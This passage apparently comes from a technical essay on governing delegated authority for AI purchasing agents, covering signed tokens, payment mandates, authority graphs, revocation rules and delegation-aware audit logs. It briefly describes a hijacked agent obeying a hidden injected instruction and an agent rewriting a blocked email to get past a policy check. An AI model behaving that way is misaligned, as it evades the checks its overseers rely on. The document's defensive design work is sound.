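The supplier can see two limits in C's token but can't tell who added either. Dana might have written both, or C might have written the second. If A gives another sub-agent the same 12,000-dollar limit, the same calculation produces the same code, so the two sub-agents hold identical tokens. A can prevent this by adding a condition that identifies C, but the design doesn't require it to. The supplier can connect the token with Dana only if it recorded whom it issued "order-881" to.

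Birgisson and colleagues count some of this concealment as a benefit. In their main example, a service gives a user named Bob access to a file without learning who he is, because another service has confirmed his identity. This protects Bob's privacy, but it also means the file service's own log can't show who read the file.

Nobody has a list of all the copies of a macaroon. A macaroon is a string of characters, so an agent can paste it into a message, a log or a prompt for another model. Like any bearer token, it works for whoever has it, unless a condition ties it to a particular holder. On a single computer, by contrast, the operating system can control where capabilities go. In the designs that Miller and colleagues prefer, program A can pass a capability to program C only if A already has one that lets it reach C.

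### Signed blocks restore the names

The firm can recover the names by having each party sign its own part of the token. Dana signs a block that lets the holder of A's key spend up to 20,000 dollars. A signs another block, attached to Dana's, that lets the holder of C's key spend up to 12,000. C signs the order. The supplier checks the signatures to see which key was used to set each limit. No one can use a copy of the token without C's private key.

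Signed blocks are also better evidence than macaroons in a dispute. Checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who knows K can also make one. If the firm denies that C placed an order, the supplier can't prove otherwise with a macaroon, because it could have made the macaroon itself. The supplier can't forge Dana's signature, and an auditor can check that signature without knowing any secret.

Birgisson and colleagues sketch a public-key version of macaroons in which each holder makes a new key pair for the next holder, certifies the public key for part of its own authority, and hands over the private key. The new keys make it hard to link one use of a token with another, which helps privacy but makes actions harder to attribute. A block signed with an unknown key shows that someone set a limit, but not who. A holder that made the next holder's private key could also have used it to sign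 an order itself.

To supply names, then, C should make its own key, and somebody has to record whose key is whose. Ellison and colleagues expected this and wanted the record to be good enough for lawyers and private investigators. They thought it needed less protection than the grants of authority, because an error in it gives nobody access. That is an advantage over a directory whose errors can give the wrong person access, but the record is still a register.

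### Payment mandates

Companies are now trying carried proof with agents in payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user authorises a purchase with a signed mandate. According to *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), the protocol uses a hash to bind the mandate to the contents of the transaction, also binds it to the holder of a particular private key, and returns receipts.

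Suppose Omar approves $2,500 worth of paper from the supplier and signs a mandate that contains a hash of that order and identifies C's key. The hash no longer matches if C changes the paper to toner, and a thief can't use the mandate without C's key. The supplier gets evidence that C could act for Omar and of what Omar approved. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, by comparison, authenticates the agent to the merchant.

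Omar has to see a finished order before he signs a hash of it. If he wants C to buy supplies while he is away, he has to sign conditions instead, and a program has to check whether each order meets them.

C could also present a valid mandate twice. The signature would still be valid the second time, so the service has to keep a record of which mandates it has accepted. Blackburn and colleagues cite researchers who extended Google's protocol to stop replays when many requests arrive together. The extension lets a service accept each mandate only once and adds checks on the context in which an agent presents it.

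### The Provable Authority protocol

Blackburn and colleagues, five executives of ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services, describe the company's protocol in their paper of 1 September 2026. They start from the objection that a signed grant proves what someone granted but not that the grant is still in force. They therefore divide the job of proving authority among three components.

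An organisation keeps a versioned authority record of who may act, for what purpose and within what limits. When someone with authority delegates to an agent, a separate grant record shows who granted what, and under which version of the authority record. Each change to a grant adds a linked entry and leaves the earlier ones intact, so an auditor can see what the agent was allowed to do at any past moment. The grant record doesn't itself let the agent spend money, which requires a credential that works for one transaction and expires within seconds or minutes.

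If the firm used the protocol for C's orders, each would go through these steps:

1. C proposes an order. Software writes the payer, payee, amount, currency, expiry and other details in a fixed format and computes a hash of them.
2. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks the proposal against the current authority record, the grant and other evidence, such as whether the payee's details are up to date.
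3. A ledger reserves the money from the remaining budget.
4. If the grant requires human approval for an order of this kind, a person with independent authority approves that exact hash.
5. The system repeats its checks and issues the single-use credential, which works only with C's current session key.
6. The program that sends the payment recomputes the hash from the actual instruction, confirms that it matches, uses up the credential and submits the payment.

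At 10:01 on Wednesday, C's $7,000 order for Dana would fail at step 2. C's grant still has a limit of $12,000, but the authority record now has a limit of $5,000, and the protocol requires an order to be within every limit that applies.

The reservation in step 3 prevents overspending that signatures can't. In the paper's example, a company, Acme, lets a purchasing agent spend up to 5,000 dollars per payment and 25,000 per month with approved cloud vendors. With 5,000 left for the month, the agent proposes two payments of 4,000 at the same moment. Each is within the agent's limits, so if both checks read the same balance, both payments would go through. The ledger handles them one at a time, so one succeeds and the other fails for lack of budget.

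The agent then proposes paying 50,000 dollars to a new vendor. Acme's finance director and another authorised person must approve the same hash. If someone changes the vendor's bank account after the first approval, the hash changes and both people have to approve the new one. Their approval covers only that payment, and the agent's own limit stays at 5,000 dollars.

This is the most complete of the designs, but the paper only describes an architecture and reports no trial results. The grant record has a field for rules on redelegation, but in the worked example Acme's agent may not delegate further, so a step like the one from A to C is never tested. The paper lists the risks that remain: an authorised person can approve a fraudulent invoice, an attacker who controls a legitimate agent can use its key, and someone could break into ChainIT's systems for issuing credentials. Every service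 that relies on those credentials shares that last risk.

### How much of the central record remains

ChainIT's credential travels with the payment, but the system issues it only after checking an authority record and a spending ledger. Proof that travels with a request removes the need for a central record only for some permissions.

This view holds for B's access to price lists. The supplier needs a key to check the token and a clock to see whether it has expired, but no entry for B or count of how often B has looked. If the firm wants to withdraw access early, someone has to keep a list of cancelled tokens or answer queries about them, though a short expiry can reduce the need.

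Checking each request only against the proof it carries fails for budgets. Two orders of 7,000 dollars each satisfy "spend up to 12,000" unless whoever checks the second has a record of the first. A single supplier can keep that record itself. Every token that A derives from "order-881" contains that identifier, so the supplier can keep one running total for Dana and stop A's sub-agents when their combined spending reaches 20,000. With two suppliers, neither can see what C has spent at the other. Dana can split the money in advance, say 12,000 for one and 8,000 for the other, and accept that some may go unused. Otherwise both suppliers, or C on their behalf, have to check a shared ledger before each order.

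When each request carries proof of authority, the firm does not need to enrol every agent before that agent can act. It can keep records of its principals, their keys and their spending, and let A create sub-agents that do not appear in those records until they place an order.

A signed chain is very good evidence for an auditor who wants to know under whose authority C placed the 10:20 order. The supplier can file it with the order, and the auditor can check it years later, after C has gone. The chain shows the keys, the limits and whether the money was Omar's or Dana's. The auditor also needs the record of who held the keys, a reliable time for the order and evidence that nobody had withdrawn a grant by then.

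The proof is much less helpful to someone inside the firm who needs to know which agents may now act for whom. A service can use it to confirm the authority of the agent that presents it, if the service also checks for withdrawals. But on Friday the firm's security officer may want a list of every agent that can still spend Dana's money. The officer can't compile a reliable list by collecting tokens, because A could have made any number of them without telling anybody. The firm can have the supplier cancel "order-881", which stops all of those tokens and leaves Omar's separate token working. The officer still won't know how many agents were cut off or what they were doing at the time.

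Whether the proof shows that Omar wanted the purchase depends on what he signed. A mandate for a specific order of paper is evidence that he approved the paper, and C can't use it to buy toner. A standing grant of 3,000 dollars for supplies covers both, so the supplier will find the proof for the toner valid even if Omar didn't want toner.

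## The view that authority should be computed from a live graph

The security officer wants a list on Friday of every agent that can still spend Dana's money. Producing it requires a single current record of who has delegated what to whom, which neither the register of agents nor collected tokens can provide.

Such a record is an authority graph. Its nodes are principals, agents and resources, and its links are delegations with their scopes. Software works out what each agent may do by following the links when somebody asks. People who favour this view want the ordering system to check the graph before accepting C's order, and the officer's list to come from the same graph.

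Using one graph for both jobs is a large part of the appeal. Most firms have a chart of who may approve what, but it goes out of date because no machine depends on it. In a live graph, if a missing link blocks an order, someone will complain and get it fixed quickly. But nobody complains about a link that should have been removed, because it blocks nothing. The firm can also read the graph in either direction, from Dana down to the agents or from C back up to Dana and Omar. When Dana's limit changes, somebody edits one record and doesn't have to search for tokens.

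### Records and rules

The largest published example is Google's. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that decides who may see or change what in Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and other services. It stores each grant as a short record of the form object#relation@user. With names in place of Google's numeric user IDs, the firm's price lists might need these:

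```
group:purchasing#member@dana
folder:prices#viewer@group:purchasing#member
list:paper-2026#parent@folder:prices
```

Three records state that Dana belongs to the purchasing group, that members of that group may view the prices folder, and that the paper list is in that folder. Dana's permission to view the paper list isn't recorded but follows from a rule, written once for all documents, that anyone who can view a folder can view its contents. Rules can also make every editor a viewer, or combine groups by union, intersection and exclusion. If an administrator deletes the record of Dana's group membership, Dana loses access to every list in the folder at once.

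A service uses a "check" request to learn whether one user has one relation to one object. An "expand" request returns everyone who has that relation, arranged as a tree that shows the groups and rules through which they got it. This is close to what the officer needs. Reading only the stored records would miss most of the answer because it doesn't apply the rules.

### Keeping the answers fresh

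Google keeps copies of these records in tens of data centres, and a copy can lag behind. Suppose the firm removes B from the prices folder, and Omar then adds next year's negotiated prices. A check against a copy from before the removal would still let B read the new prices. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

Zanzibar could prevent this by consulting the newest state worldwide for every check, but the checks would be slow, and some would fail whenever distant data centres lost contact. Google's compromise is a small token called a zookie. When Omar saves the new prices, the document software requests a zookie, which encodes the current time, and stores it with the document. Every later check on that document includes the zookie, and Zanzibar may use any copy of the records at least as recent as the time it encodes. The underlying database timestamps changes in an order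 consistent with cause and effect, so any such copy must include B's removal.

When someone saves a document, however, Zanzibar checks the latest state. An order is more like a save than a read, so an ordering system built this way should use the stricter check, which at 10:01 would catch the cut made at 10:00. An ordinary check without a zookie uses a reasonably recent copy, which might date from 9:59, before the cut.

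In 2019 Zanzibar held more than two trillion access lists and handled millions of checks a second, at least 95 percent of them within 10 milliseconds. Over three years it was available more than 99.999 percent of the time. A central graph therefore need not be slow. But these figures come from sharing among people. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that Zanzibar suits fairly static structures, such as organisation charts and group membership, and has no native way to model delegation chains that agents build while they work.

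### Adding agents to a graph of people

In June 2026, Ibrahim and Li, two researchers at Huawei, proposed adding three families of relations to whatever permission system a firm already has. Their model, described in *Overlaying Governance*, is built to answer one question: why may this agent perform this action on this resource for this user?

Delegation relations record who may act for whom, so there is a link from Dana to A and another from A to B. Scope relations record the setting in which a delegation counts. Each running agent has a session, which belongs to a scope such as a project or department. Resource links connect people's existing permissions to their agents, so someone who may view a folder can let an agent view it too.

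An agent gets access only if it has a session in the resource's scope and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may use the resource. A delegation link can end only at an agent, so no chain can lead back to someone on the staff list. Links can have conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be on the company network, and the software ignores any link whose conditions aren't met at the time of the check. B's request to read the paper list succeeds only if, at that moment, Dana has access to the list, the links from Dana to A and from A to B are in force, and B's session is in the scope that covers the price lists.

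This limits what a hijacked agent can do. In Ibrahim and Li's example, an agent that reads design documents for a developer finds a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The agent has only a delegation to read, so the attempt fails. The limit doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the authority it does have, such as by ordering toner for Omar instead of paper.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions leave people's own permissions unchanged, and that every authorised agent traces back to a person who has the same permission. They also timed the model on OpenFGA, an open-source system patterned on Zanzibar, using generated data that imitated Google Drive and Slack. The largest test had about 786,000 records. One operation in five changed the graph, to imitate delegations starting and ending. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds, but the average check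 took up to 2.2 times as long as it did without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower. No agents did any work in these tests, so the results are evidence about speed but don't show how well such a graph would match a real firm.

The model's check also omits the user, even though the guiding question includes the user. It covers only the agent, the action and the resource, and the theorem guarantees only that some suitable person is at the head of the chain. This is enough for B, since reading a price list is the same act whoever it is for, but not for C. A supplier that ran the check for C would learn that C may place orders but not whose money it may spend. The link from A to C also doesn't record whose authority A is passing on. If A took C on for Dana alone, C would still be reachable from Omar unless the designer added a condition to prevent it.

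### Why a request has to name its path

On Tuesday C has two chains:

```
Dana --20,000--> A --12,000--> C
Omar ---8,000--> A ---3,000--> C
```

The smallest limit on a chain applies to the whole chain, so C may order up to 12,000 dollars' worth of supplies for Dana and 3,000 for Omar. A program that checked only C's total spending limit could add these to get 15,000 and accept a 14,000-dollar order for Dana. It must refuse that order because Dana's chain allows only 12,000 and Omar never agreed to pay for Dana's supplies.

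*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) requires every request to specify the delegation path it relies on, along with the agent, operation, context and time. Trusted software verifies the path instead of relying on the agent's claim. The agent may do at most what every link on that path allows. Other paths are "not silently combined to gain permissions", and an agent can't switch paths to escape a restriction.

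The table applies this to C, ignoring money already spent. The Wednesday column assumes that a cut in Dana's own limit also applies to C, which is not true of every design.

| C's order | Tuesday | Wednesday, 10:01 | After Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 for Dana | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 12,000 for Dana | accept | refuse | refuse |
| 5,000 for Dana | accept | accept | refuse |
| 3,000 for Omar | accept | accept | accept |

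If both of them want goods from the same supplier on Tuesday, C can still buy $14,000 worth by placing one order for $12,000 on Dana's path and another for $2,000 on Omar's.

A named path also helps when something goes wrong in the middle of a chain. Suppose the firm's monitoring reports on Wednesday morning that someone has hijacked A. C's credentials are still valid, and the token exchange standard gives the supplier no basis for refusing the order. In Agent-ZTA, the firm can write a policy that takes A's condition into account for purchases but not for reading. C's orders then stop on both chains, while B continues to read prices. A problem with an agent that isn't on the path has no effect. Reports about one agent can also affect agents further up the chain. If C takes in malicious text from a supplier's page, the policy can restrict A's work on that branch without treating A as compromised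 elsewhere.

A request fails when a report that the policy requires is missing or too old. This is the cautious choice for payments, but it means a broken monitor can halt the firm's purchasing. Khan and Syed support the design with short proofs and examples worked by hand. They ran no experiment, and they accept that only a direct comparison could show whether the design beats a well-configured existing system.

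As with carried proof, somebody still has to keep a running total for each grant, in the graph or in a ledger beside it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a case that complicates any such total, in which a purchase times out and nobody knows whether it went through. If the system releases the reserved money, C may buy the goods twice, but holding the money indefinitely may delay useful work.

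### Who loses access when Dana leaves

On Friday the firm deletes the link from Dana to A. A simple program might then cut off A and everything below it, which would stop B, C and all of Omar's orders. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. It also describes the opposite fault. If C had passed some of Dana's authority to a delivery-booking agent at another company, a program that searched only the firm's own records would leave that agent running.

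Under their rule, an agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the deleted link:

lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that software can get to from a trusted starting point by following links in the graph G, e is the deleted link, and the backslash means "except those in". The software explores the graph once with the link and once without it, and the difference is the set of agents to cut off. B is still reachable through Omar and A, so it keeps its access to the price lists. (This assumes that Omar's grant lets A look up prices.)

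Liu and colleagues tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and in 13 of the 25 at least one agent had authority from more than one parent. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another parent. Their rule kept the agent every time, while the simple cascade always cut it off. Those results follow from the definitions. The frequency of agents with more than one parent is more informative, although the researchers set up the workflows themselves. A cascade confined to one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed an organisational boundary.

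Two departures on the same day should be processed together. Suppose Omar also leaves on Friday, and a script works out the effect of each departure separately from that morning's graph. Without Dana, B still has Omar behind it, and without Omar, B still has Dana. The script therefore cuts off neither A nor B, and B keeps reading price lists with no one behind it. The script should instead delete both links first and then check who is left. In about 21 percent of nearly 40,000 sets of simultaneous withdrawals in random graphs, processing each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent that should have been cut off.

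Ibrahim and Li assume a central authority that every agent can reach, which an outside supplier may not accept. VERA avoids this by having each organisation sign its own links, so the supplier can use evidence it already holds to verify who has lost authority. Verification took under half a second for a graph of 2,000 nodes. Liu and colleagues leave open how news of a withdrawal reaches the supplier in time.

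Their rule determines only whether an agent still has authority. That isn't enough for C, which is still reachable through Omar after Friday but must not keep its authority over Dana's money. Liu and colleagues say that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. One repair is to give the graph separate nodes for "C for Dana" and "C for Omar", much like the compound principals in the logic of Lampson and colleagues. Deleting Dana's link then removes "A for Dana" and "C for Dana" but leaves Omar's pair in place.

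Some permissions require several people to agree. If the firm wants both Dana and Omar to approve any order above 10,000 dollars, losing either of them should block such orders, but a rule that accepts any surviving path would still allow them. Ibrahim and Li allow for joint approval by having a trusted program confirm it before anyone adds the link. So for each permission, the designer has to decide whether one path is enough, all are necessary, or the path must lead to a particular person.

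### Whether C keeps its 12,000 dollars

When the firm cuts Dana's limit to 5,000 dollars on Wednesday, it doesn't change any link below Dana. Two of the recent designs would treat C differently at 10:01.

Tallam represents the party behind an action as a "composite principal", an ordered list of everyone in the delegation chain. Each entry records a party's identity, the permissions it held when it delegated, when it delegated and how long the delegation lasts. The agent at the end of the chain may use any permission that appears in every entry and hasn't expired. Dana held at least 20,000 when the chain began, so C keeps its 12,000.

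Tallam's reason is that a grant should depend on what the delegator could legitimately confer at the time, whatever authority the delegator has gained or lost since. This is easier to accept for gains than for losses. If Dana had told A to spend "up to my limit" and the firm later raised that limit to 50,000, few people would want A's budget to grow without anyone deciding that it should. If Dana instead lost authority, the rule would let a job that Dana had properly started finish. The rule also helps auditors, because the same list, action, policy and session state always produce the same decision.

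Ibrahim and Li judge an agent by the graph at the moment of the request. At that moment, the person at the head of the chain must have the permission and each link's conditions must hold. They argue that agents' circumstances change too much for a token with fixed contents to reflect them. Their published rules cover yes-or-no permissions such as viewing, so the firm would have to express the amount as a condition. On the same principle, though, C has 5,000.

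The current-state rule has the stronger argument for spending limits. If C kept its 12,000-dollar limit, Dana could get around the cut by asking C to place the 7,000-dollar order that Dana may no longer place. A firm that cut the limit because it suspected fraud would have restricted Dana but not Dana's agents.

Tallam's architecture narrows the difference between the two rules by requiring every delegation to expire. Long jobs must renew their grants repeatedly, and a grant renewed after the cut could not exceed 5,000 dollars. With hourly renewals, the two rules would differ for at most an hour. That may be tolerable for price lists, but an agent could spend 12,000 dollars in that time.

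A firm can also apply both rules and require each order to fit within both what Dana validly granted and what Dana may spend now. ChainIT's payment protocol works roughly this way. C then gains nothing if Dana's spending limit is later raised, but a cut to that limit applies at once. However, each order needs a fresh lookup, and a typing error in Dana's record can stop every agent below Dana within a minute. If the firm wants the weekly paper order to continue after Dana leaves, it should make the purchasing department the principal.

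If the graph holds only current grants, an auditor who checks it on Monday will find none from Dana. The firm therefore has to keep old versions of the graph or a log of changes from which it can rebuild them.

The evidence for Tallam's design is limited to the core of its policy engine. Attenuation held in every trial and each decision took a few microseconds, but the whole system has not yet been tested with working agents.

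### What no algorithm can predict

Software can always work out who may act now, because the graph has a finite number of links to follow. The officer may also want to know whether a series of steps the rules allow could eventually let C spend more than 12,000 dollars for Dana, which is harder to work out.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether it is safe. They model a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights in certain cells and, if they are there, makes a fixed sequence of changes, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a row or column. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the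 right to read it. The system is safe if no sequence of commands lets an unreliable party pass a right to someone who didn't already have it.

Although these commands have no loops and no branches after the opening test, a designer can choose commands that make the table imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Cells in the table represent the machine's tape, each command carries out one of its steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will halt, so none can decide for every system whether a right will leak.

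Despite this result, someone may be able to prove that a particular permission system is safe. Harrison and colleagues draw a comparison with the grammars that define programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people prove particular grammars unambiguous. The 1976 paper also gives a method for deciding safety in systems where each command makes only one elementary change, though it describes such systems as "not terribly realistic". In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later identified two errors in the paper, neither of which overturns the main theorem. One was in a proof about these restricted systems, and they supplied a corrected proof.

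Also in 1976, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which software can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. It belongs to a family now known as take-grant systems, which represent rights as a graph and have four rules for changing it. A party with a "take" right over another may copy any right the other has. A party with a "grant" right over another may give it any right of its own. Parties may also create new nodes and give up rights.

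When every node is a party that can act, the test for a leak is simple. A right can spread to anyone connected to a current holder by take or grant links, whichever way those links point. The test stays easy even if parties can create new nodes without limit, so a lead agent that starts 10,000 sub-agents doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable. The question is impossible to answer in the general case because people can write any commands they like. Take-grant systems gain their predictability by giving up fine control. A party that can pass rights to another can pass on everything it has, and the rules can't express limits such as "price lists but not the budget" or "up to 12,000 dollars".

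Designers should keep the rules for changing the graph few and fixed, and prevent agents from editing them. Attenuation is a good rule to start with. Tallam makes it a condition of every delegation and argues that software can then check in advance whether a right could leak.

The officer's question about C then has an answer, at least for what C may do directly. C could go above 12,000 dollars for Dana, because A holds 20,000 and may issue C another grant, but no sequence of delegations can take C past 20,000 unless Dana or the firm grants more. Each exception makes such questions harder to answer. For example, if a rule let A raise its own limit when a deadline is close, the 20,000-dollar limit on C would no longer hold.

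## The view that each action should be logged with the authority behind it

People who favour logging want software to record every action as it happens, along with the delegation the agent was using. They would put most of their effort into this log because it is enough to show what C did last Wednesday. Working out what C might one day be able to do for Dana is hard, and for some permission systems no algorithm can do it.

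The strongest argument for this view is that an unused permission does no harm. Agent A can spend 28,000 dollars for its two principals, but in a quiet week it may spend only 2,500, on one order. The invoice, the boxes in the warehouse and any dispute with the supplier all come from that order. People who set limits have to guess what a job will need and usually guess high, so a limit is a poor guide to what the agent does. A log also outlasts the permissions. By the following Monday, the firm has deleted Dana's delegations, C has shut down and its tokens have expired, but the log entry for 10:20 on Wednesday is still as useful as when it was made.

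*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that better prevention doesn't remove the need for a log. It gives the example of an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. Safety training and testing make such emails rarer, but they don't provide evidence about what happened in this case.

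Article 12 of the EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. An agent that buys office supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even where the duty applies, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) says Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given question about an agent.

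### The attribution gap

Plenty of software already logs what agents do, but the logs often don't show whose authority an agent used. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for properly authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. They think such a call is more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate. If C places an order with its own valid credential, the order passes every formal check, but the firm may still not know whose money C spent. A survey they cite suggests that most organisations have this gap in at least some of their systems.

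In an ordinary application, one login connects a change to a user. When a request goes through several agents, an investigator has to match entries from separate logs with different formats and clocks, and some of those logs may already be gone.

A token that names both the person and the agent, as South recommends, narrows the gap. But suppose Dana has given A two jobs, restocking the office and equipping a new branch, each with its own budget. The log entry "C for Dana" would not show which job C's action was for.

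### Two graphs and a missing link

Mishra and Sharad (2026) try to show in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that better searching can't fix this. They work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs.

Engineers usually follow work through a large system by tracing. A program that receives a request gives it an identifier and passes the identifier to every program it calls, and all the events with that identifier form a trace. Traces yield a graph of which events caused which. Mishra and Sharad add a graph of authority that links each delegation to the delegations created under it. For example, Omar's grant to A is linked to A's grant to C. Neither graph shows which events took place under which delegation, and standard logs omit this link between the graphs.

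The graphs do not always match. If C's order times out and C tries again an hour later, the second attempt may start a new trace under the same delegation. If A compares prices once for both Dana and Omar and then has C place two orders, one trace contains work for two delegations.

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the problem with six events. One agent is working under two delegations, called P and Q here, at the same time, and its actions are mixed together in the log:

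| Event in the log | Trace | One possible assignment | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in Drive | 1 | P | P |
| Read a Slack channel | 2 | Q | P |
| Read a second file in Drive | 1 | P | Q |
| Read a Confluence page | 2 | Q | Q |
| Post to Slack | 2 | Q | P |
| Write a file in Drive | 1 | P | Q |

In the first assignment, each delegation has its own trace. In the second, P was a job to read a file and a channel and then post a message, and Q was a job to read a file and a wiki page and then write something up. The log is the same under both assignments.

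The second assignment in the table isn't the one in the paper. Mishra and Sharad instead give all the Drive events to one delegation and the rest to the other, but every Drive event in their example is in trace 1, so this produces the first assignment again. The slip doesn't damage the result, because their full proof works with any two different ways of dividing the events. Let E be the events, C the causal links, a the details recorded about each event, and R the true assignment of events to delegations. Logging keeps the first three and discards R:

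log(E, C, a, R) = (E, C, a) = log(E, C, a, R′)

Any other assignment of events to delegations would give the same log as R, so nobody can recover R from the log. With six events and two delegations there are 64 possible assignments, and 62 of them give each delegation at least one event.

The theorem is limited because it assumes that the recorded details carry no information about the delegation, and real details often do. On Tuesday, a 7,000-dollar order from C can't have been placed for Omar, because his chain only authorizes orders up to 3,000 dollars. A 2,500-dollar order could have been placed for either principal. The proof therefore rules out a method that always works, but a good investigator may still get a particular case right. Experiments are needed to measure how often guessing works.

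### Four requirements and a gateway

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a log from which people can reconstruct everything done under a delegation:

1. Every event carries a lasting identifier for its delegation.
2. The log keeps authority separate from causes, so that one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can include several delegations.
3. The log links each delegation to those created under it. A search for Omar's grant to A then also finds what C did with its share.
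4. Actions in different tools have common names, such as read, write, share and invoke, so that one search covers them all.

Many firms already attach a session or task number to each event, but these numbers don't reliably identify the delegation behind it. Retries can split one delegation into several sessions, sub-agents on other systems start their own sessions, and a flat number can't show that one grant came from another. Adding a "delegation_id" field isn't enough either if agents can enter any value, since a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

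They therefore put a gateway between the agents and their tools. When Omar delegates to A, the gateway issues an identifier tied to Omar's authenticated login. When A delegates to C, the gateway issues another that points back to the first. It stamps each tool call with the right identifier, without reading prompts or the contents of files. If a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway logs it as "unbound". An unbound order gives an auditor a clear reason to investigate, whereas a blank field could also mean that the logging failed. The gateway in this design only logs calls, so the unbound order still goes through.

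For C's order at 10:20, the main fields might be:

```
time                   Wed 10:20
delegation_id          del-77       (A to C)
delegation_parent_id   del-52       (Omar to A)
principal.user_id      omar
agent.agent_id         agent-C
tool.name              supplier-orders
action.semantic        invoke
action.outcome         success
```

The entry shows which budget to charge, but not whether C stayed within its limit, because the published format has no dedicated field for the amount of an order or the terms of a delegation. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. The firm needs to add the amount and a copy of the delegation's terms as they stood at 10:20.

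The log should include refusals as well. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose email is blocked by a policy check, and which then rewrites the message and gets it approved. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way around it. Suppose the ordering system refuses C's $7,000 order for Dana at 10:01, and at 10:05 C orders $3,000 worth of the same goods on Omar's budget. Without a record of the refusal, the second order would look normal to an auditor.

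### What the experiment measured

Mishra and Sharad generated synthetic data for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents and ran three workflows 3,000 times each. In the first, an agent read from several tools in parallel and combined the results. In the second, agents started sub-agents and passed authority to them. In the third, an agent kept retrying and changing course. Between 60 and 80 percent of events had trace identifiers.

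They then tried to recover each delegation's events without the gateway's stamps. They grouped events by trace, by closeness in time (using whichever window worked best), and by a combination of trace, session, time, user, agent and tool, which resembles what security teams do now. The table shows the share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, as a median, with the 5th percentile in brackets:

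| Workflow | By trace | By time | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
| Sub-agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retries | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

Grouping by trace failed in two workflows because the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces in parallel reading and 55 in retries.

The combination's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the measure doesn't penalise a method for including events that belong to someone else. A method that put the whole log in one group would also score 100 percent. A second measure counts how many groupings fit the evidence. The combination left a median of 1,543 possible groupings for parallel reading and 107,718 for sub-agents, compared with 169 and 10,856 for grouping by time. The paper's text gives 10,856 as the result for grouping by trace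 and 79 percent as the result for the combination, but its results table lists both figures under grouping by time.

Grouping by trace did well in the sub-agent workflow, which is the closest to the purchasing example. Mishra and Sharad attribute this to their simulator, which happened to give each delegation a single connected trace. A delegation chain that crosses from the firm to the supplier probably wouldn't have a single connected trace, but the experiment didn't include one.

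With the gateway's stamps, reconstruction recovered every event and left only one possible grouping. This follows from the design, because the gateway records the answer at the time. It applies only to calls that go through the gateway, and coverage was set to 80 percent in the simulation. The experiment is better evidence that the usual methods can fail badly than that the new one would work in a real firm.

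In a small test with real tool calls, stamping each event with the authority behind it added 247 bytes per event and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. If 10,000 agents made 100 calls each, the stamps would take up about 247 megabytes. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overheads at production volumes, but they could grow a lot before becoming a reason not to stamp events.

### A standard vocabulary for provenance

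A firm that wants to record more than the delegation can use PROV, a vocabulary that the web standards body W3C published in 2013 for describing where things came from. PROV has entities (things such as files or orders), activities that use and produce them, and agents responsible for the activities. C's order might look like this:

```
order         wasGeneratedBy      place-order
place-order   used                Omar's request for paper
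place-order   wasAssociatedWith   C
C             actedOnBehalfOf     A
A             actedOnBehalfOf     Omar
```

Surapani and colleagues point out that following the "actedOnBehalfOf" links reproduces the delegation chain. The same record connects the order to the request that prompted it, which a delegation identifier doesn't do.

The record becomes ambiguous when an agent is shared. A also acts for Dana, so the full record contains the line "A actedOnBehalfOf Dana" as well, and the order then traces back to both principals. PROV lets whoever writes the record tie such a link to a particular activity, and a firm with shared agents has to do this every time.

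PROV is only a vocabulary, with no rules about who may issue a delegation identifier or how to mark a missing one, so Mishra and Sharad offer their format as a more specific profile of it. PROV also doesn't protect records from tampering or match up the records of two organisations. A detailed record can grow very large, because a single job may draw on thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full provenance for risky actions and a summary for the rest.

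### Making changes to the log visible

Anyone who can edit the log can change "Omar" to "Dana". The usual defence is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
```

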